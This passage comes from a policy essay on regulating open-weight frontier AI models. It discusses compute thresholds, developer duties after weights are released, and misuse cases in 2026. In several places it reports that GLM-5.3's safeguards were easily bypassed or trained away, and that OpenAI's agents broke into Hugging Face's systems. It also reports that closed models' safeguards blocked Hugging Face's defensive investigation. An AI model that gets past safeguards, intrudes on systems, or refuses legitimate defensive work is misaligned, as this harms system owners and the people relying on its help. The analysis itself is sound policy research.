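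This only partly supports the premise that few developers can reach the frontier. Few can get there first, because that takes compute on a scale that followers don't have, but a dozen or two can follow within months. These followers do rely on the leaders, but mostly for ideas that nobody can take back and for data they could replace at some cost. Action against distillation would probably delay them by months, and tighter chip controls might delay them for longer. Neither would let the leading companies block what other developers eventually build.

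Distillation will also become harder to stop as open models improve. Lambert observes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open models may be easier to learn from. A leading company can close the account of a customer who distills its models, but this doesn't prevent distillation from open models whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

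## Training compute as the test of who is regulated

Chinese developers get close to the leaders with a fraction of their computing power. This is awkward for legislators, because the laws that followed the 2023 debate mostly identify the riskiest models by their training compute.

### Why legislators chose compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips. The EU's AI Act relies on this. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the Act expects providers to know in advance when a model will cross its compute threshold. By contrast, no one can test what a model can do until it exists.

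A compute threshold also seemed to cover the right companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how this worked while developers improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs. Regulators could use scaling laws to estimate roughly how good a model would be from its training inputs. The runs needed chips and energy that governments could track, and only large companies could afford such runs, so a high threshold exempted everyone else.

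DeepSeek reported spending $5.328 million on pre-training V3, which took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At that price, reaching a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $16 million, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup> about $160 million, counting only the final training run. Most developers still could not afford the higher figure, but a well-funded start-up could afford the lower one.

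### The thresholds and their status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequence data (van der Geest, 2025, *Bigger Might Not Be Better*). The order also covered data centres that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1.

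| Rule | Compute threshold | Other condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> | None for the reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the provider can contest the result | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
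| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its category of models "with systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Systemic risk means roughly that a model's capabilities could do serious harm across the EU market. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it has, but may argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, and it must update the threshold as technology changes.

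In California, anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations has to publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it also has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature at first used a different test, based on the developer's spending on compute. Its bill of June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3, at $5.576 million, would have met the cost condition. But the original model had to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, the obvious candidate for that model at the time, at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The clause would therefore probably not have covered V3 even if someone had proved the distillation.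 Amendments later replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Which open-weight models cross the lines

A rule of thumb gives a model's pre-training compute from two numbers:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. For a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, *N* is far smaller than the total number of parameters.

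| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (the base of R1) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
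| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Just under | No |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Probably | No |

The figures for the two newer models with known token counts come from their developers' papers, *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the number of active parameters. K3 would cross the European threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. That is barely more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

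A regulator can partly check these estimates. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but has to trust the developer for the number of tokens. A regulator can also compare the compute estimate with the hardware used. V3's pre-training took 2.66 million GPU hours, so the estimate implies that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is plausible because it is around a third of the H800's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic.

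None of the five models reaches the American lines. Llama 3.1 405B is over the European line and R1 is under it, even though R1 is clearly better at mathematics and science, because R1 took less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch estimates that GLM-4, which Z.ai's predecessor Zhipu released in January 2024, took 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which puts it over the European line even though Z.ai's far more capable GLM-5 is under it.

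V4-Pro's pre-training compute is estimated at 3% below the European threshold, a smaller margin than the error in the rule of thumb. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and distilled them into one. If these steps took the same share of compute as R1's extra training, about 5%, the total would be 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the threshold. Van der Geest warned that developers might design models to stay just below a threshold. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did so, and its limited supply of chips would explain the figure equally well.

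### The European exemption for open-source models

Crossing 10<sup>25</sup> matters more for an open developer than for a closed one. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

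The licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model. R1's MIT licence does, but Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. In this respect, too, the Act places lighter requirements on R1 than on Llama.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. The exemption makes sense for documentation because publishing a model already reveals much of what the paperwork would contain. But developers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, and publishing the weights does none of this. The Act's recitals add that early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release.

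This reasoning is sound if the Act puts the right models in the category. But a dangerous open model trained with little compute gets the exemption by default until the Commission intervenes.

### GLM-5.3 and the compute that comes later

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, "every gain comes from post-training". In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 built 105 working attacks on ExploitGym within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Z.ai adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". CNA noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the results, although later tests by the American and Japanese institutes support those on building exploits.

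A regulator who relied on pre-training compute would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as the same model. Whether a law would distinguish them depends on how it counts the compute used in later training.

The American order of 2023 did not specify whether training after the original run counts towards the total. California's law includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The EU counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. In early 2025, Caputo doubted that this word would cover reasoning models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since interpreted it broadly to include fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. None of the laws counts the compute a model uses when it answers, though using more compute at that stage also makes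 a model more capable.

So the post-training of GLM-5.3 does count in the EU, but it may not have been enough to reach the threshold. The model card cites the GLM-5 paper and gives a similar total size (753 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion), so this estimate assumes that the base took about as much compute as GLM-5. Z.ai would then have needed another 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach the threshold, nearly half as much as pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes about 2*N* operations to generate each token and another 6*N* to learn from it, where *N* is the number of parameters in use. With *N* at 40 billion, the total would reach the threshold after about 10 trillion tokens of attempts. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, which would be 0.05 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, but outsiders can't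 tell how much Z.ai used.

Compute was also only one factor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as crediting more training environments and more diverse tasks as well as more compute. An environment here is a simulated workplace with a task and an automatic check. Building good ones takes skilled people and time, which even an exact count of training operations would not measure.

The rules are looser still for people who modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if their own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If another company had downloaded V3-Base and turned it into R1, it would have used about 5% of V3's compute and would not have legally counted as the provider of a new model. A company modifying Llama 3.1 405B could use up to 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the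 compute of V3's entire pre-training, and stay within the limit. California's law is at least as lenient, because it covers only developers who themselves use, or intend to use, 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A good reason for a high limit is that thousands of people fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, and few of them could carry out a risk assessment. But a share of compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's abilities, and it becomes less reliable as post-training becomes more effective.

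### The critics and the first filter

Van der Geest, of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, objects to compute thresholds on the grounds that DeepSeek has broken the link between compute and capability, and that harm depends on how people use a system. The Dutch tax authority used a fairly simple algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and the false accusations that followed drove families into debt and led to suicides.

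The Dutch case was a disaster, but it has little bearing on frontier rules, because a government can regulate both its own agencies' use of software and the most capable models. Caputo points out that frontier rules generally add to rules for particular sectors. Van der Geest would be right if a compute threshold were a country's only AI law, but the EU's AI Act covers much more than that.

Her argument about DeepSeek is stronger, though she overstates it. More compute still helps a developer that keeps its methods fixed, and DeepSeek used about three times as much for V4-Pro as for V3. But compute has become less useful for comparing different developers or models from different years. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests, while using at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek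 trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer one took at most a third as much compute.

Test scores are only loosely related to training compute. When Epoch used scores to estimate the compute of models whose true figures were known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 times the true figure, which reflects how efficient that model was. It also placed Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B above the European threshold, although the model's true figure, 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is below it.

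Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify, early and with little effort, which models to examine more closely, and then decide what to do based on that examination. The European law works this way, since a provider can contest the presumption. Van der Geest would accept something similar that used compute as one criterion among several, alongside capability evaluations.

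This defence works better for models that the filter catches by mistake than for those it misses. Epoch's 2025 list of 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco and one from Inflection. No one considered either a danger to the public, and if a closer look clears them, the mistake results in some paperwork. But the filter misses R1 and probably GLM-5.3, so they don't get a closer look.

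Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. In 2025 a European Commission spokesman told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point supports raising the threshold, and the second supports lowering it. To cover DeepSeek's V3, the EU would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which would also bring in many ordinary models.

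Even at the present thresholds, the number of models above them is growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model to cross the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

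Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is convenient for a regulator, but it would make the DeepSeek problem worse. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so from February 2025 the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is more compute than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and 14 times as much as was used for V3.

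A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to identify who is likely to reach a new capability first, because the leaders use enormous amounts of compute, but it works badly for finding the developers who will make the same capability freely available a few months later.

### Other tests, applied to DeepSeek and Z.ai

Legislators have three main alternatives: test what models can do, let a regulator designate them one by one, or regulate large companies instead of models. This is how they would probably have dealt with the two hard cases at the time of release:

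| Test | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Not covered | Unclear |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| General ability close to the leaders' | Covered | Covered, if a lag of months counts as close |
| Dangerous capability | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Designation by a regulator | Covered if the regulator chooses | Covered if the regulator chooses |
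| Company revenue above $500 million | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate in 2023. Of the tests in the table, they give the most sensible results for R1 and GLM-5.3. They would exclude R1, which Ball had judged too weak for truly dangerous uses, and include GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The AI Act already allows for such tests, because a model can count as high-impact based on evaluations and benchmarks as well as compute.

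Such tests are difficult to carry out. A regulator using a score threshold would have exempted GLM-5.3 on the basis of the Japanese institute's faulty first run, and a developer that wanted a low score could arrange for similar mistakes. Regulators also can't test every model. Caputo asks how the AI Office would decide which of the many general-purpose models to examine, and suspects that in practice it would fall back on the compute threshold or a short list of familiar companies. Public leaderboards would be a better guide. Developers can easily inflate their scores, but those seeking customers have little reason to lower them, and R1 and GLM-5.3 both did well on these leaderboards.

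**Designation** lets a regulator respond to surprises. When designating models, the European Commission may consider size, data, compute and number of registered users, among other things. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek. But the number of registered users is a poor measure for an open-weight model. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and people running those copies don't need an account with Z.ai.

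Designation also depends on an official deciding to act, possibly against the government's wider aims. When DeepSeek became famous, the Commission was promising to cut red tape, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules. Companies also find it harder to plan for an official's judgement than for a numerical threshold set in law.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes **rules for large companies** that spend very large sums on AI research and development, perhaps on the order of $1 billion a year. It argues that many of the risks come from how a developer works, including how it uses models internally before releasing them, and that no single model's training compute reflects this.

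A spending test removes the counting problem that GLM-5.3 poses, because the rule covers everything a regulated company does, whether it trains a new base model or improves an old one. It also exempts small developers without requiring an estimate of their training operations, and accountants already know how to audit spending. California's law partly follows this approach. Its heaviest duties depend on revenue, but the company must first have trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

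DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample. It gave R1 away and charged far less than OpenAI for API access, so its revenue was very probably below $500 million. California's test would also count the revenue of any affiliate, though, possibly including the hedge fund High-Flyer. A spending test would probably also miss DeepSeek, as well as Z.ai, whose compute budget is a small fraction of Anthropic's. The rule would cover Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, if the law could reach them. It would thus divide the Chinese developers by the wealth of their owners, leaving the start-ups that made R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 unregulated.

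Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works well for the leaders but poorly for the followers. A government could combine it with capability tests for any model that ranks near the top of public leaderboards, whoever made it. That would have covered both R1 and GLM-5.3, but later than a rule based on compute or company size, which can apply before a model exists. A leaderboard ranks a model only after people can use it. A regulator can still act then if the model is closed, but for an open-weight model it has at most the time between the announcement and the publication of the weights, which was about two weeks for GLM-5.3. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in such an interval.

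## Control and responsibility after weights are released

A developer has as much control over an open-weight model as over a closed one until the weights are public. Until then, the developer can test the model, retrain it, limit it to chosen partners or cancel the release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can carry out only some of the usual duties of a frontier company.

### Why a release cannot be undone

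Weights are ordinary computer files, so people can keep copies offline and share them under another name. If Z.ai removed GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, new users would have to find it elsewhere, but existing copies would still work. Withdrawing the licence would affect only people who choose to comply with it.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication of the weights as the point where the developer's relationship to its model fundamentally changes. For example, a closed developer can move every customer to a corrected version of its model, but someone with a downloaded copy can keep using the old version, and anyone who finds the fault useful presumably will do so.

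### The duties one by one

| Duty | What the developer can do once the weights are public | Result for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Everything a closed developer can do, though it also has to consider what others could turn the model into | Survives, but gets harder |
| Refusal training | Train the model to refuse, knowing that others can undo this | Weakens |
| Screening users | Check the customers of its own service | Ends |
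| Monitoring use | Watch its own service | Ends |
| Fixing faults | Publish a corrected version beside the old one | Weakens |
| Reporting incidents | Report what victims and investigators find out | Weakens |
| Withdrawing the model | Stop offering it | Ends |

Many people use open-weight models through the developer's own website or API, and for them nothing in the table has to change. Z.ai can screen and monitor its subscribers just as Anthropic can. The losses of control arise when people run the model themselves or get it from another host.

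Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars in compute. Many users would not need to retrain the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with building exploits even without such techniques. It considered GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

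Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. As with DeepSeek-R1, people who download the weights probably get only the training, which is the weakest layer, because the other two normally run on the host's servers. These are also the users the developer knows least about.

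Releasing weights makes incident reporting less effective. A developer may still have a legal duty to report incidents, but it can only report those it knows about, and downloaded copies don't send it logs. Developers therefore have to rely on testing before release to catch many of the problems they could find and fix later in a closed model, and they can't correct mistakes in that testing once the weights are released. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

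### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tried to find out in advance how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did what a well-equipped attacker might do. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, giving it web access for the biology work. They then compared the result with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time.

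The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had itself rated below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards. It might slightly increase the biology capabilities already available from other open models, but it did not advance them substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The margins were small, though. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss added little partly because earlier open models were already close to the experts on this test.

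This is a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because it measures what the developer cannot prevent. Its weakness is that the result depends on the training methods available at the time. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to anticipate the jump to GLM-5.3, which surprised even Z.ai. An outsider with less skill and compute would have achieved less, but outsiders can keep working on a released model indefinitely.

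### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that an attacker has less to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than earlier safeguards added after pre-training.

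This is the most encouraging result on safeguards for open weights, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, and most people now run strong models with such tools. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering probably would not help much with hacking. Knowledge of biological threats is fairly separate from other knowledge, and most users never need it, but finding a flaw in a program takes similar skills to fixing one. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's cyber ability as emerging while the company scaled up post-training. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably also spoil the model for programmers, its main customers.

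### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two-week delay before the model's weights came out in August 2026, Axios reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release before. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

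The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* gives the release date as 28 August, while the Italian site noze.it's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. Other people adapted the model within days. By 2 September, according to noze.it, one set of compressed versions had 74,544 downloads, and other groups had released several more. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but KIberblick still calls the hardware requirement brutal, with a minimum of 217 gigabytes of memory. The model card later listed 37 compressed versions and three with further training. Most public changes to GLM-5.3 were therefore attempts to make it smaller, and there is no reason to think them malicious, but the list would not show models retrained for crime, because people don't post those on Hugging Face.

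It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. The model card explains at length how Z.ai ran its capability tests but gives no results from the safety work, and a month later Fasano and colleagues still found the safeguards easy to defeat. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash seems to have been delayed less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights but not yet the larger model's. noze.it counted almost five times as many downloads of Flash as of the full model by 2 September.

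The two-week delay gave defenders a warning and partners some time to look for flaws. Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That programme had been running for over four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Two weeks is short for the same job, since somebody has to write, test and install a repair for each flaw. Still, if a developer plans to publish the weights anyway, even a short delay can help.

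### Who the developer is

Frontier rules usually place duties on "the developer", but it is unclear who that is when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third runs it.

Anysphere, an American company that SpaceX has since bought, built its model Composer 2 on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere offers the model inside Cursor, its coding tool. It can see what Cursor's customers do, which Moonshot cannot, and it can also change the model or switch it off. In effect, an open model has become closed again under a different company's control, and Anysphere could carry out nearly every duty in the table above.

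Rakuten AI 3.0 illustrates the problem of tracing a model's origins. The Japanese company Rakuten launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that people who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. They could check because developers usually publish such files with a model's weights. Customers of a closed product have nothing similar to inspect, and even a published file is easy to edit. The same article traces Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, to Alibaba's Qwen.

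Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, Rakuten could have spent up to about $1.8 million on training, at the prices DeepSeek reported for pre-training, without taking over the provider's duties. Those duties would stay with DeepSeek, which doesn't control Rakuten's version. Dividing duties by what each company can do would make more sense. The original developer can test the base model and describe it honestly, the company that modifies it can test the changes, and the host can screen customers and stop abuse.

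Z.ai makes a small attempt to involve hosts through its GLM-5.3 licence. According to noze.it, a company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Companies that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere are exempt, and Flash is released under the ordinary MIT licence, which has no such clause. The largest cloud companies probably need this review least, since they already have security departments and reputations to protect.

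Such conditions are also difficult to enforce. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that open-source licences are copyright licences, and that courts have not settled whether weights can be copyrighted. Developers sometimes publish a separate list of forbidden uses, but the standard licences grant such broad rights that the list may have no legal force. Alibaba, for example, releases most Qwen models under a permissive licence and has a usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Even when a restriction is valid, the developer usually cannot tell when someone has broken it.

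Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What the documentation contained | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Fields about safety | 75.2% |
| A licence | 85.0% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The study partly relied on counting words related to safety, which probably makes the documentation look better than it is, because a card can mention a risk without giving any useful information about it. Chae and colleagues found that many cards contain a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail.

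They also describe a problem of "hidden heritage". Developers often train on another model's outputs without recording this in a standard way, so a company that builds on the resulting model can't tell where its refusal habits come from. The House committees make a related complaint that American businesses may use products containing a Chinese model that someone has adapted and renamed. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. That would help customers learn where a model came from, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone had tested the modified version.

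### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the debate over open weights its main concept, marginal risk. This is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools, such as search engines. If a model explains how to write a fraudulent email, the marginal risk depends on how much easier it makes the fraud for someone who could have written the email anyway.

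The paper proposes six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that the available research, on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models.

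The concept is useful, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each of five successive releases makes some crime 10% easier than the one before. Each looks harmless compared with the last, but together they make the crime 61% easier. Closed models are also an awkward baseline, because their safeguards keep criminals from using some of the ability that test scores show.

### Misuse recorded in 2026

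In June 2026, criminals could already buy AI models built for malicious use, prompts that defeat safeguards, and stolen API keys. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that they could now build their own versions of these tools by downloading GLM-5.2. But many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had seen in real use were poor, and most criminals did not yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale. In August, the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Open-source agent software can also direct a closed model, so its use alone does not show that the attacker ran an open-weight model.

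The best-documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October, about a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Seven financial institutions reported breaches, which affected more than 68,000 people, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them, and its breach exposed names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits; KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 people affected and Hana Bank 89 (The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026)). The attacker targeted weaker supporting systems, including a service that loan brokers use to look up applications, and did not break into the banks' core systems.

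The American security company CrowdStrike investigated attacks on South Korean banks, and the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) summarises its findings. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source program from China that directs AI models to search for weaknesses in computer systems, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which can run other companies' models. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was likely a Chinese speaker seeking money. When Mint reported on the case, the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

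Kapoor and colleagues' steps make it less clear that this is the harm critics of open weights predicted. Criminals broke into banks long before these models existed, and the attacker chose systems with weak defences. But AI probably made the attacks faster. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

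It is much less clear that publishing the weights made a difference. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, the attacker likely reached DeepSeek's model through an API proxy or reseller. If so, the attacker didn't run a downloaded copy of that model, and a company providing access could have checked the customer or noticed the attack. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the operation already used Grok 4.6. The case is fairly good evidence that cheap, capable models with weak safeguards help criminals, but weak evidence about the effect of downloadable weights. Open weights may still have contributed indirectly, because they let many companies host a model and compete on price, including some that do little to check their customers.

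CrowdStrike knew which models the attacker had used because the attacker had left session histories in open directories on a server. Otherwise, investigators might have had little idea. OpenAI or Anthropic can search their own logs for abuse, but when someone runs a model on private hardware, nobody else has a record of it. Recorded misuse will therefore understate the misuse of downloaded models by an unknown amount, and a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

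The case also shows how little a developer can do after an open release. ARTEX's developer announced that the tool would get no more updates and would become closed-source because of the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. This may keep later improvements from criminals, but the copies they already have still work.

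### Privacy, research and defence

The features of open weights that prevent monitoring also make them useful to many honest people. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to an outside company. No technical change would let the original developer watch for abuse while preserving this privacy, because the developer would have to see what the user is doing.

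Researchers benefit from open weights because they can examine and modify the model. They can also test it without asking permission, as CAISI did when it checked Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2. With a closed model, outside testers depend on the developer for access and can't be sure the model will stay the same from week to week.

The best example of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct the attack, which can look much like planning one. Closed developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a recent victim may not have time to apply, and a small organisation may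 not be approved.

Nobody has measured these benefits on the same scale as the risks. The benefits seem largest for models well below the level at which strangers could use them to do serious damage, because privacy and research matter as much as they do for stronger models and misuse matters less. It is harder to weigh benefits against risks for a model that can build browser exploits. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find and fix many, and Zhang cites an early poll in which experts seemed to think attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

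### The Commerce Department's advice

In July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 405B came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report on whether to restrict open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to the weights.

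This was sensible advice for 2024. Llama 3.1 could do little that seriously worried anyone, and a ban would have immediately hurt researchers and small companies. The events of 2026 don't show that it was wrong to wait, since even the attackers in South Korea may not have needed a downloaded model.

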